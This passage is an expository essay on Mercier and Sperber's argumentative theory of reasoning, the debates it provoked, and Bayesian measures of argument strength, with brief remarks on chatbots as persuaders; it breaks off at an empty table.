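# The argumentative theory of reasoning and persuasion by strong arguments

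## What the argumentative theory claims

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science about why humans can reason. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who proposed it, hold that this ability evolved mainly for use between people. It lets speakers produce arguments that may convince others, and it lets listeners judge those arguments. An argument, in this sense, is a conclusion together with premises offered as reasons to accept it. A premise is a statement that the listener has to accept, whether from prior belief, by checking it, or on trust. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) sets out the theory at length. Later versions are called the interactionist theory.

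If listeners are good judges of arguments, as the theory holds, weak arguments should have little effect on their views, while strong arguments should persuade them even when they dislike the conclusion or distrust the speaker.

### The bat and the ball

The theory grew out of a puzzling finding. Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people small problems in logic and probability, and educated adults have gotten many of them wrong. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball.

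A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people immediately think of ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10, and the ball costs five cents. Mercier and Sperber remarked in an interview with Boyd (2018), *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, that anyone who has been to school can do this algebra. Yet most people stay at ten cents. Thinking longer often doesn't help, because people spend much of that time finding support for the answer they already have.

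Suppose several people discuss the problem, and one of them has seen the trick. She can tell the others to assume the ball costs ten cents and add up the prices. They don't need to know whether she is good at maths, because they can do the addition themselves. In experiments on such problems, groups often settle on the right answer once one member has understood it. So people who are poor at catching their own mistakes can be quite good at recognising a correction when someone else explains it.

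In *The Argumentative Theory*, a talk for the website Edge, Mercier (2011) recalled how Sperber came to his idea. Psychologists were accumulating evidence that people reason badly, but Sperber was one of the few people to question the assumption that reasoning exists to give the individual better beliefs and decisions.

### Inference, reasoning and argument

Much of the argumentative theory depends on defining reasoning narrowly, as the ability to find reasons for a conclusion and to judge the reasons that others give. Psychologists use "inference" for any process that derives a new belief, expectation or plan from earlier ones, and most inference goes unnoticed. A pedestrian who sees a car coming fast stays on the kerb without telling herself why, and a shopper takes the usual box of cereal off the shelf. Mercier contrasted these cases with a shopper who has never bought chocolate spread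 before and stands comparing brands, prices and calories. Of the three, only this shopper is considering reasons, and therefore reasoning in the theory's sense.

Unlike an inference, which happens in a mind, an argument is a structure of premises and a conclusion that someone can write down. Mercier and Sperber illustrate the relation between the two with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Few people have ever looked for a reason to believe that they exist, but nearly everyone who is shown the argument finds it convincing immediately. Philosophers still dispute what makes it a good argument. People sense that the conclusion follows before they can explain why, if they ever can.

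Mercier and Sperber think that every argument ends in a judgement of this sort. At each step of a long argument, the listener either has the intuition that one thing follows from another or doesn't. The mechanism that supplies the intuition works unconsciously, like the mechanisms that recognise faces. So when Mercier and Sperber call an argument strong, they primarily mean that it strikes a listener as strong. That intuition can be wrong, like any other, so how strong an argument seems may differ from how much it should persuade the listener.

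### The older view and the rival claim

Most research on these questions in recent decades has used dual-process theories. Mercier (2025) describes their common core in the encyclopedia entry *Reasoning and Argumentation*. System 1 is a collection of quick, effortless and unconscious processes that are broadly reliable but prone to systematic errors. System 2 is slow, conscious reasoning that is supposed to correct those errors. In the bat-and-ball problem, System 1 produces the wrong answer, ten cents, and System 2 should correct it.

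Mercier and Sperber find it hard to believe that reasoning exists to correct intuition. Reasoning produces new mistakes, and people who reason about an intuitive answer tend to justify it rather than correct it. Some dual-process theorists add that reasoning allows us to cope with novelty and anticipate the future, but Mercier and Sperber reply that this describes learning in general. They accept that reasoning sometimes corrects a bad intuition, but they doubt that this can explain why humans have an ability that takes so much effort, or why it has its peculiar features.

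The most peculiar of these is myside bias, the tendency to produce arguments mostly for one's own view, which many psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong*, Mercier told Farrell that a mechanism for reaching sound beliefs should concentrate on reasons why we might be mistaken. Instead, people concentrate on reasons why they are right, and they accept superficial reasons that favour their first hunch. This is a serious defect in someone seeking the truth alone, but it is to be expected in someone trying to convince another person, because arguments for the other person's view would not help to persuade them.

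The rival claim is that the main function of reasoning is argumentative. "Function" is meant in the biological sense of an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet are used for both walking and running, but their flat posture suits walking better, which Mercier and Sperber take as strong evidence that walking is their main function. They propose to treat reasoning the same way, by asking which use best fits its strengths and weaknesses. This leaves open why arguing would have benefited both speakers and listeners enough to evolve. On the argumentative theory, reasoning is a specialised form of intuition about reasons, rather than a separate faculty that oversees intuition. It looks all-purpose because there can be reasons for almost anything.

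Not all dual-process theorists were persuaded. Jonathan Evans, a founder of the approach, wrote in a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article that reasoning may well have evolved for argument, but that humans have since put it to another use, imagining consequences. He pointed to politicians who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the results. In another commentary, Wim De Neys noted that people who get reasoning problems wrong still take longer over them when intuition and logic conflict, which suggests that they are trying to follow the logic even with nobody to argue against. Mercier and Sperber replied that solitary reasoning may bring real benefits and that their claim concerns only the *main* function of reasoning.

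That answer makes the theory harder, but not impossible, to refute. They had already said what would count against it, such as evidence that people can easily set their bias aside. The dispute matters less for persuasion, where the question is whether people judge other people's arguments well. They might do so even if reasoning had evolved for some other purpose.

### Producing arguments and judging them

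The theory makes opposite predictions about how people produce arguments and how they evaluate them. Someone who produces an argument starts from the conclusion and looks for premises that the other person will accept. Someone who evaluates an argument starts from the premises and asks whether they support the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber told Boyd that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments. They look for reasons that support their own side and do not bother to check whether those reasons are any good. They are much more demanding and objective when they judge other people's reasons.

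The laziness makes sense in conversation. A speaker can offer the first passable argument that comes to mind and try another if it fails. The speaker can leave the listener to find the weak points, since the listener has more motive to look for them. If two people disagree and both want the right answer, each can build the case for one side and examine the case for the other, which takes less work than each surveying the whole question alone. This division of work fails when nobody is there to object. Mercier's example is a person who broods alone after a quarrel with a partner and comes up with one reason after another why the partner was to blame, when a neutral friend might have questioned the first reason.

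According to the theory, listeners judge arguments fairly only when they have, in Mercier and Sperber's words, "no particular axe to grind". People with a position to defend treat an opposing argument from the start as something to rebut, so their evaluation turns into producing counterarguments. This exception is large, since it includes a good deal of politics.

In a popular summary of the theory, which Edge quoted in its introduction to Mercier's talk, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt said that evolution designed reasoning "to help us win arguments". Mercier and Sperber said this kind of reading was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. Speakers want to persuade, but listeners want to be well informed, and arguing would be pointless if listeners could not tell a good argument from a bad one.

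### From Sperber's first papers to 2025

The idea that reasoning begins in dispute is much older than the argumentative theory. Mercier's encyclopedia entry cites Aristotle, who defined deduction as a kind of discourse, and traces the idea of the solitary reasoner largely to Descartes. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget wrote in 1928 that "logical reasoning is an argument which we have with ourselves". When Boyd asked Mercier and Sperber what they had added, they named the evolutionary framework, an account of how reasoning fits among other kinds of inference, and new evidence along with a reinterpretation of existing evidence.

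Sperber began developing the theory in a 2000 book chapter. Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, described reasoning as "an evaluation and persuasion mechanism" and denied that it was, at least directly, a mechanism for producing knowledge. Mercier, his former student, joined him in gathering the psychological evidence, and their 2011 article appeared with replies from other researchers. Mercier and Sperber (2017), in *The Enigma of Reason*, extended the theory from arguments to justifications, the reasons people give to defend what they have done or believed. Mercier and Sperber call this wider version "interactionist" and the opposing view "intellectualist".

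Sperber's tone changed over time. In 2001 he warned that a significant share of the beliefs people pick up from others are probably false. He said this happens even when communication works as it should, because part of its purpose is to influence others. By 2018 he and Mercier were telling Boyd that most everyday exchanges of reasons are cooperative, and that politics gave grounds for cautious optimism. The two statements are compatible, but they lead a reader to expect rather different things of a skilled persuader.

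### Vigilance, and what gets past it

The theory draws on a broader idea about trust from *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have mental checks against being misinformed, by accident or on purpose. They compare these checks to the way pedestrians on a crowded street trust one another not to collide but still watch each other a little, and more closely when someone moves oddly. Some checks concern the speaker, who may be incompetent or dishonest, and others concern the message, which may clash with what the listener already believes. Kourken Michaelian disputes the importance of such checks in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) and defends a more optimistic view of communication.

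Vigilance also makes communication harder for honest speakers, because a listener who rejects everything surprising will reject surprising truths. Arguments offer a way around this. Sperber and colleagues imagine two friends, Andy and Barbara, gossiping about a third, Steve. Andy thinks Steve is single. Barbara thinks Steve has a girlfriend, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says it, so she mentions that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the trips, and if not, he will probably take her word for them. Either way, he can now see for himself why Steve might have a girlfriend.

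An argument can convince even listeners who don't trust the speaker at all. Sperber observed that a known liar could still convince an audience of a mathematical truth by giving a clear proof. Listeners who respond to arguments can therefore learn from people they would be foolish to take at their word.

A proof is an unusually safe case, however, because the audience can check all of it, as they can with the five-cent ball. Andy is in a weaker position because he cannot check everything Barbara tells him. If she invented the trips to New York, he might judge correctly how far such trips would support her conclusion and still end up believing something false. She could also mislead him by saying only true things, if the trips are real but she knows that Steve's employer has just opened an office there and does not mention it.

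Sperber recognized that a flawed argument can persuade if it passes whatever checking the audience is likely to give it. Checking takes effort, listeners have to do it at the speed of speech, and most real arguments leave steps out. But he thought a good argument is harder to fake than honest testimony, and that lies become harder to sustain as the liar tries to keep them consistent with everything else the audience knows. Ten years later, Mercier and Sperber expected the better arguments to prevail on questions with no provable answer, but conceded that these might not always lead to the truth.

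Good arguments are hard to fake, but how much this protects listeners depends on who is arguing. A large language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, will argue for whatever position its user assigns and can keep searching for premises that a particular listener will accept. Mercier's entry mentions studies in which conversations with a chatbot had large and lasting effects on people's attitudes. Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones serves a listener well as long as good arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. It may serve them less well when someone can produce good-looking arguments for any side.

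## Why arguing and listening to arguments could evolve

In an argument, the speaker has to find reasons, and the listener has to think about them and may end up believing something false. If natural selection still favoured both producing arguments and judging them, both parties must usually have gained from the exchange. Mercier and Sperber start from a principle used by biologists who study animal signals, that communication lasts in a species only if it benefits both senders and receivers. Senders who gain nothing stop sending, and receivers who keep losing stop paying attention, which leaves the senders without an audience.

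### From signals to arguments

Some signals are reliable because they are hard or impossible to fake. A weak stag lacks the resources to grow large antlers, so large antlers are good evidence of a strong stag. Likewise, anyone who says "I am not mute" shows that it is true. But most of what people tell each other would be just as easy to say if it were false. Speakers sometimes gain by misleading others, so listeners need a way to judge which claims to believe.

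Epistemic vigilance does this by checking both the speaker and the message. According to Mercier and Sperber, children begin to adjust their trust to a speaker's competence by the age of three. Checking whether a message is coherent with existing beliefs takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, and the listener tends to notice a conflict. She can then reject the message, or she can weigh her trust in the speaker against her confidence in the old belief and revise whichever is easier to give up.

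This filter also stops true messages. Suppose a listener gains one unit by acting on a true message and loses four by acting on a false one. She should act only if the message is more than 80 per cent likely to be true, since at 80 per cent the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). If she puts the chance at 60 per cent because she doesn't know the speaker well, she should ignore him. When he is right, she then misses something useful and he fails to get his message across. Mercier and Sperber remarked that few readers would accept their article's conclusions on trust alone.

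An argument can persuade a listener to accept a message she would not otherwise accept. The speaker looks for premises that she already believes or will accept on trust, then shows her that, given those premises, accepting the conclusion is more coherent than rejecting it. A good enough argument could raise her confidence in the conclusion from 60 per cent to above 80 without changing her opinion of the speaker.

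In an example of Mercier's, a couple, Sarah and Martin, are choosing between two apartments. Sarah prefers the one in Soho. If Martin just says that they should take the one in Brooklyn, she is unlikely to give way. So he points out that the rent is lower there and that his commute would be shorter. If Sarah cares about their budget and Martin's time, she can hardly accept these points without giving them some weight. She answers that the Soho apartment is larger and that her own commute from Brooklyn would be worse. Each has now heard the other's reasons, so they should choose better than if one had simply deferred.

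Mercier and Sperber also suggest an order in which arguing and evaluating arguments could have evolved. Listeners were already checking messages for coherence. Speakers then began to display the coherence of what they said by giving arguments. This favoured listeners who could tell real coherence from a show of it, which in turn favoured better arguments, in what they call "a kind of arms race". On this account, the first person to argue did not need an audience trained in judging arguments, because people already noticed incoherence.

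Mercier and Sperber's account depends on arguments helping true messages more than false ones. Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from accepting a true message and loses 4 from accepting a false one. She hears 100 messages, of which 60 are true, and every true one comes with a convincing argument, so accepting those earns her 60 units. If 15 of the 40 false messages also come with convincing arguments, she loses 60 units by accepting them and does no better than if she had ignored everybody. She benefits from listening to arguments if fewer than 15 false messages come with convincing ones, and is worse off if more do. Mercier and Sperber call arguing an "honest display" because the audience can inspect what the speaker puts forward. They accept that a speaker may offer an invalid argument and hope that nobody notices, and that people argue for whatever it suits them to have others believe. So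 their account requires strong arguments to favour true conclusions on average, but does not by itself explain when they do.

### Premises accepted on trust

In Mercier's second example with the same couple, Sarah plans to take subway line A. If Martin tells her to take line B instead, she may not listen, but she probably will if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. This is a good argument, but Sarah has not been to the station and accepts its only stated premise entirely on Martin's word.

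The argument reduces how much she has to take on trust. To accept the bare advice, she had to rely on his whole judgement, including his knowledge of the network and of where she was going. Now she only has to believe his report of one thing he saw, and she can work out the rest herself. This explains why arguments can succeed where advice fails. The argument still depends on his honesty, just as Barbara's hint about Steve depended on hers.

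The theory's definition of reasoning leads to the same point. *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Mercier, 2012) says that reasoning deals with whether a premise is a good reason to accept a conclusion, which is separate from whether the premise is true. The philosopher Maralee Harrell made this distinction in a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article. She wrote that evaluating an argument properly means assessing both its content (whether the premises are true) and its structure (whether they would support the conclusion if they were true), and complained that research on people's skill with arguments often ignores the difference.

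According to the theory, a listener uses her sense of what follows from what to judge whether a reason supports its conclusion. To judge whether the reason is true, she relies on the rest of her vigilance, which includes her trust in the speaker and her background knowledge. Mercier gives the example of someone who says that you shouldn't drink this milk because it smells bad. The argument draws on the same intuition that would stop you from drinking if you smelled the milk yourself. But if the bottle is in another room, you have only the speaker's word that the milk smells bad.

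A good judge of arguments will therefore reach false conclusions less often when she can easily check the premises. The rent for the Brooklyn apartment is in the advertisement, and Sarah can look up the commute on a map. Most of the arguments that Mercier and Sperber have in mind are about similarly local matters, such as who forgot to close the door, or whether John was lying or mistaken. In arguments about medicine or foreign policy, people have to take far more of the premises on trust.

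### What the theory predicts

Critics of evolutionary psychology often complain of "just so stories", plausible but untestable accounts of the distant past. Mercier and Sperber know this complaint, and admit that archaeology can offer hardly any evidence of early humans arguing. They therefore look for signs of the function in how reasoning works today, as they did with feet and posture. They would count the theory as falsified if these signs were missing, or if the main features of reasoning fitted some other function better.

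The theory makes different predictions for speakers and listeners. Speakers should be biased and lazy, and the couple's conversation shows why laziness makes sense. When Martin says that his commute would be shorter, Sarah replies that hers would be longer. He then points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He could have included that in his first argument, but Sarah might instead have said that she has had the longer commute for years, or that her new route would run through rough parts of the city at rush hour. Preparing for every objection would take far more effort than waiting to hear which one she raises.

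In another of the 2011 commentaries, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe disputed that bias and laziness serve a persuader well. He reported experiments in which essays that raised and rebutted the other side's points won more agreement than essays that left them out, and concluded that one-sidedness makes arguments weaker. Mercier and Sperber replied that writing an essay is no more a basic skill of argument than writing a novel is a basic skill of language. Their reply seems right about conversation, where the speaker gets another turn to answer objections. But when a speaker has only one chance to persuade, preparing for objections should help, and speakers with the time and patience to prepare should argue better than most people do in ordinary talk.

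Listeners should be demanding, since accepting a bad argument can seriously harm them. They should also be objective, by which Mercier means able to recognise a strong argument even when it challenges their views or comes from a source they distrust. Otherwise they would reject messages that good arguments could have led them to accept.

If people reason best when they judge other people's arguments, then reasoning should give better results the more they do this. Dialogue exposes people to arguments they did not produce, and disagreement makes them examine those arguments carefully. Mercier predicts how well reasoning should work under each combination of dialogue and disagreement.

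| Situation | Little or no conflict of views | Conflict of views |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People collect reasons for what they already believe and accept weak ones | The option with the most available reasons wins |
| Receiving an argument with no chance to discuss it | The argument is too weak to create real doubt; people think of counterarguments, and it fails or backfires | The argument is strong enough, or the opinion weak enough, that people move towards its conclusion |
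| Discussion | Arguments for the shared view pile up unexamined, and opinions may become more extreme | People examine each other's arguments, and the best-defended view gains influence |

The middle row shows why the theory is hard to test. When a person hears a strong argument and doesn't change her mind, this seems to be evidence that listeners aren't objective. Mercier replies that she may have judged the argument fairly and found that it didn't outweigh everything else she believes. Sarah can agree that Martin's shorter commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer Soho. If they were arguing by text and Martin's phone died, he couldn't answer her objections, and she might end up more convinced of her view than before. Mercier has also suggested that people sometimes refuse to change their minds because they don't want to look like flip-floppers, and not because their reasoning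 is at fault.

Both explanations are plausible, but together they can account for almost any single failure to persuade. A fair test therefore has to compare how similar listeners respond to strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion.

Mercier concedes that the good performance of groups is not, on its own, strong evidence for the theory, because the older view never implied that groups should reason badly. Failures of people reasoning alone are better evidence, since the older view does not predict them. So are cases in which the easiest choice to justify differs from the best one. In one experiment, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a larger one shaped like a cockroach. Most took the cockroach, apparently because it is hard to justify preferring less chocolate. Mercier and Sperber called this certainly the wrong choice, given what psychologists know about disgust.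 Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, answered that if our ancestors had faced a choice like this, the person who reasoned would have done better. Whether a choice counts as a failure of reasoning can thus depend on the environment being considered.

### What speakers and listeners gain

Jean-Louis Dessalles, who studies the evolution of language, agreed with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning comes from arguing, but thought they had failed to say how arguing benefits the arguer. They had written that arguments improve the information humans share. He objected that natural selection works on individuals, and shared knowledge belongs to no individual in particular. If an argument only corrects the listener's beliefs, the speaker has no reason to make it.

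Dessalles proposed that people argue to show off. Someone who publicly exposes a lie or an inconsistency gains status, and someone who can explain away an apparent inconsistency keeps their status. This would explain why people argue so much about trivial things. He added that scholars would have been less keen to write commentaries on the article if the journal had left their names off.

Mercier and Sperber answered that the benefits they had in mind go to individuals. A speaker gains by getting a listener to believe or do something that suits the speaker, and when the two are coordinating it often suits the listener too. People show off with almost any ability, including running and fighting, but these abilities impress others because they are useful for something else. They wrote that reasoning is "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail", because speakers mostly don't polish their arguments,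 as they should if arguments had evolved for display.

The first part of this reply answers the objection. The second allows a milder version of Dessalles's idea, in which people work harder on their arguments when they have an audience to impress. The difference may be small for persuasion, because if listeners win status by catching errors, they have another reason to examine arguments closely.

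David Pietraszewski's commentary is a greater problem for the prediction that listeners are objective. When people argue about which side of the river the bear is on, they all need the right answer. Other claims matter mostly because of what they lead people to do, or because agreeing with them shows which side one is on. When agreement signals loyalty, Pietraszewski expects listeners to care about who is arguing as much as about what they say. Mercier and Sperber welcomed the observation and suggested that discussions that drive people further apart may serve this kind of purpose. But they attributed this to other social abilities that use argument, rather than to reasoning itself. Their reply preserves their claim about reasoning but makes it less informative about people, because on questions of loyalty a listener may judge an argument fairly and still form her beliefs on other grounds.

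John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky doubted that better reasoning would have helped anyone to persuade. They argued that emotional appeals are easier to produce and follow, so someone with an unusual gift for logic would have had no advantage over a demagogue. In a study they cited, children discussed science problems that many people get wrong, and were persuaded more by confident classmates with the wrong answer than by classmates who reasoned better.

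Mercier and Sperber replied that emotional appeals benefit the speaker only as long as listeners yield to them, and listeners who want to be well informed do better to rely on reasons. As for the children, the best available arguments sometimes support the wrong conclusion. Geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century were mistaken because of the limits of what was known at the time, not because they reasoned badly.

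The example of Wegener is fair, but using it means conceding a good deal, because it shows that careful listeners can reach a false conclusion through arguments that are good given everything they know. Listeners also have an interest in resisting emotional appeals, but that does not mean they evolved the ability to do so reliably.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that selection should favour being right over being persuasive. He imagined two people disagreeing about whether a danger is real, where the one who sees the danger survives and the one who argues brilliantly that there is none dies. Mercier and Sperber replied that this overlooks the listeners, who want to be well informed. They also hold that people make most decisions about how to act by intuition, so spotting a danger such as a bear would not normally involve reasoning.

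### Reasoning for oneself

Other critics defended a role for reasoning in private thought. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, wrote that reasoning had become "exapted", a biologists' term, as its use shifted from arguing to imagining consequences. The philosopher Keith Frankish thought that people first learned rules of inference by arguing aloud and then applied them in inner speech. He added that one-sided reasoning might even be useful in private. It is tiring to keep changing one's mind, so people may collect arguments to protect their current opinions from later doubts.

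Mercier and Sperber replied that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would presumably have strengthened resolve directly. This reply is somewhat hasty, since evolution often uses existing abilities. Their better argument is that defending one's own opinions in this way probably does more harm than good.

On a third view, inspired by the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, private reasoning is conversation that has moved inside the head, and its function is to help the individual think. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran pointed out that if reasoning were for persuasion, discussion should make people better at defending what they already believe, but it often leads them to change their minds instead. They did not claim that the Vygotskian view is clearly better than the argumentative theory, and they accepted that myside bias fits the argumentative theory better.

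Mercier and Sperber answered that they had always included the listener's side of the exchange. They also argued that the comparison with conversation supported their own view. A programmer who wanted a computer to reason on its own would not need to build in a dialogue between two parties, and the reasoning programs of the time had none. If human thought is structured as a dialogue, they argued, it must have been shaped mainly for argument. But a trait can keep its original structure after its function changes, and the Vygotskian view proposes that this happened to reasoning. The reply therefore supports the idea that reasoning began in conversation, which both sides accept, better than it supports the claim that its main function is argument.

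Salvador Mascarenhas reached a related verdict on their 2017 book in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason* (2019). He called their approach an important advance in understanding one part of human reasoning, but denied that it discredits earlier research, which he considers a valid way to study another part. Mercier and Sperber had allowed in 2011 that several definitions of reasoning might each identify something worth studying, so the two sides may disagree less than the book's tone suggests.

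### Genes, culture and groups

Philosophers and psychologists who reviewed the book were mostly friendly to its central idea. In *Why reason?*, the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny (2018) described the usual view that people first learned to reason privately and later did it together. Apart from some minor complaints, he thought the book argued well for the reverse order. In *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, Chater and Oaksford (2018) agreed that reasoning is a type of intuition, but were less sure in what sense, if any, it is a "module" (a specialised mental mechanism). They also asked how one person's rationality relates to the rationality that emerges between people.

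The second question is important for persuasion. A group of biased people might find the truth by criticising one another even though none of them would have found it alone. Pesonen (2022), in *Argumentation, cognition, and the epistemic benefits of cognitive diversity*, applies this idea to science, where cognitive biases may help researchers divide up the work. But good results from a group do not show that any one member will judge a persuasive speaker well when nobody else is there to object.

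Another question is who gained from myside bias in the past. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, disputed that reasoning must have evolved because it benefited individuals rather than groups. She also questioned whether reasoning is modular and whether myside bias is optimal. Wolfe's essays give some support to the last doubt, since they were more persuasive when they dealt with the other side's points.

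Mercier and Sperber wrote in 2011 that people rarely reason in order to improve laws or discover techniques that benefit everyone, and that a benefit to the group would not be enough to show that reasoning evolved by group selection. This is a fair demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that groups played no part in the evolution of reasoning.

Another reviewer, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, was convinced that reasoning has a social function, but less convinced that genetic evolution had fitted it to that function. In a generous review, which Sperber quoted in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, she wrote that reasoning, like sex, "works better when another person is involved". Culture is the obvious alternative, since children may learn to argue, and to judge arguments, from the people around them.

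Mercier and Sperber had earlier compared arguing to language, which may be an adaptation even though every child has to learn a particular language. They knew of no report of a culture without argument. The skill also appears early. In an experiment Mercier describes, one character told three-year-olds that a dog had gone a certain way because he had seen it go there. Another gave a circular reason, saying that it had gone this way because it had gone in this direction. The children tended to believe the first character.

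Findings like these don't settle whether people learn to judge arguments largely from their culture or whether the skill depends mainly on genes, because children everywhere grow up among people who give reasons. A culturally learned skill could differ between societies and could change within a generation or two when new kinds of persuasion appear, whereas a mainly genetic one would change much more slowly.

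### What an evolutionary argument can show

The evolutionary argument explains why speakers and listeners might have such different habits, and psychologists can use it to decide what to look for. It cannot show that listeners are good judges. Evidence of very poor judgement would count heavily against the theory, more than evidence of good judgement would support it, because, as Mercier and Sperber admit, good judgement is also compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is for.

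For listening to evolve, responding to arguments only had to leave listeners better off, on average, than ignoring them. In the example with 100 messages, a listener who believed 14 of the 40 false ones would still be slightly better off. Natural selection could therefore have left people open to a fair amount of deception, especially on matters where a mistake did their ancestors little harm.

A further limit is that the averages come from past conditions. Mercier and Sperber point out that the same people argued on some occasions and listened on others, usually to people they knew. Mercier adds that dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, even if only a common interest in the truth. Newspapers and television already depart from these conditions, because their audiences cannot answer the arguments they encounter.

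People can answer back to a chatbot, but it never depends on their advice in return, and whoever deploys it may have no stake in whether they are right. It also doesn't have to save effort as Martin does, so it could prepare for every objection Sarah might raise. The theory's account of lazy speakers is about people, so it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to be lazy.

People may still be able to resist such a persuader. If listeners can tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, they should be able to do so whoever is speaking. They are easier to mislead about the premises themselves. Sarah accepts that line A has broken down because she knows Martin, who has little to gain from lying about the subway and would have to face her that evening. With an unfamiliar speaker and a subject she knows little about, she would have much less basis for judging whether the premises are true.

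## When a strong argument is evidence for its conclusion

An argument can convince nearly everyone who hears it and still be a poor guide to the truth. Researchers who study persuasion often choose their "strong" arguments by asking a test group which ones seem strong. As the psychologist Ulrike Hahn wrote in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (2020), this shows only what the group thought, and the group may have been wrong. Judging whether a listener ought to be persuaded requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Hahn and her colleague Mike Oaksford take such a standard from probability theory.

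### The Bayesian account

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, treat the reasons in an argument as evidence for its conclusion. Their account is Bayesian, which means that it represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. If C is a claim and e is the evidence for it, then

P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) / [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | not C) × P(not C)]

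P(C) is how strongly the listener believed the claim beforehand, and P(C | e) is how strongly she should believe it now. P(e | C) is the probability of this evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not C) is its probability if the claim is false.

The likelihood ratio, P(e | C) divided by P(e | not C), measures how far the evidence should move her. Her new odds on the claim are her old odds multiplied by this ratio. If she starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, a ratio of 3 takes her to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 should leave her belief unchanged, however impressive the evidence sounds. In this sense, an argument's strength is how far it should move a listener, regardless of how far it actually does.

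Hahn's example is the argument that a drug is safe because no trial has found side effects. If nobody has run a trial, the argument provides no evidence of safety, because no side effects would be reported whether the drug was safe or not. Suppose that a trial of a harmful drug has an even chance of missing the harm, and that a trial of a safe drug never finds any. One clean trial then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises confidence in the drug's safety from 50 to 67 per cent. Ten independent clean trials have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise it from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

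Critical thinking textbooks list arguments of this form as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Their usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explained why the ghost argument is much worse than the drug argument, although both rely on an absence of evidence. If a drug were harmful, a decent trial would probably show it, but no test we have would be likely to detect a ghost, and most people already find ghosts improbable.

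They also showed why an absence of evidence usually supports a conclusion less than a positive finding does. If a test detects 70 per cent of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless ones, a positive result favours toxicity by a ratio of 14 (70 to 5). A negative result favours harmlessness by a ratio of only about 3 (95 to 30).

Hahn accepts this standard for the sake of accuracy. We can measure a belief's error as the squared difference between the probability a person gave a claim and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Mathematicians have shown that people who want to keep this error small should follow Bayes' rule, however the world turns out. But the rule updates the beliefs a person already has, so two people who start with different opinions can both respond correctly to the same argument and still disagree. Like logic, the rule also cannot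 establish that a premise is true.

### Allowing for an unreliable speaker

When a listener can't check a premise, her only evidence for it is that somebody has asserted it. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) works out the consequences. Suppose a fact would settle whether a claim is true, and a speaker has a 60 per cent chance of reporting that fact correctly and otherwise picks his answer at random. The probability that his report supports the claim is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false. Such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the claim should raise it only to 80 per cent.

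A more impressive fact would not help the speaker, because the listener's doubts about him limit how far he can persuade her. In a calculation with the same 60 per cent reliability, Hahn and colleagues raised the likelihood ratio of the message itself from 2.25 to almost ten trillion, and the listener's belief still levelled off well short of certainty. An untrusted speaker can therefore achieve only so much with invented statistics, at least when the listener keeps her doubts in mind.

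People seem to combine the two considerations in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, and Dave has read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students said that Jimmy should be more convinced by fifty experiments than by one, and by *Science* than by the email. The number of experiments also mattered more when the source was reliable, as the Bayesian account predicts.

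The students did not have to ask why Dave mentioned these experiments and not others. But a speaker can be reliable about every fact he reports and still mislead people by his choice of facts, as Barbara could with Steve's trips to New York.

### An advocate who keeps trying

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this choice can matter. An advocate wants a listener to believe a claim and searches for an argument the listener will find convincing. Each try succeeds with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The listener initially thinks the claim is 50 per cent likely to be true.

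If the advocate makes one try and comes back with a convincing argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and she should raise her confidence to 75 per cent. Suppose instead that the advocate makes n tries and reports only a success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7ⁿ if the claim is true and 1 − 0.9ⁿ if it is false. Both chances grow with n, but the chance for a true claim is soon close to 1 and can grow little more, so the ratio between the two falls towards 1.

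| Tries | Chance of finding a convincing argument, claim true | Chance, claim false | Likelihood ratio of hearing one | Belief after hearing one | Belief after learning that the advocate found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
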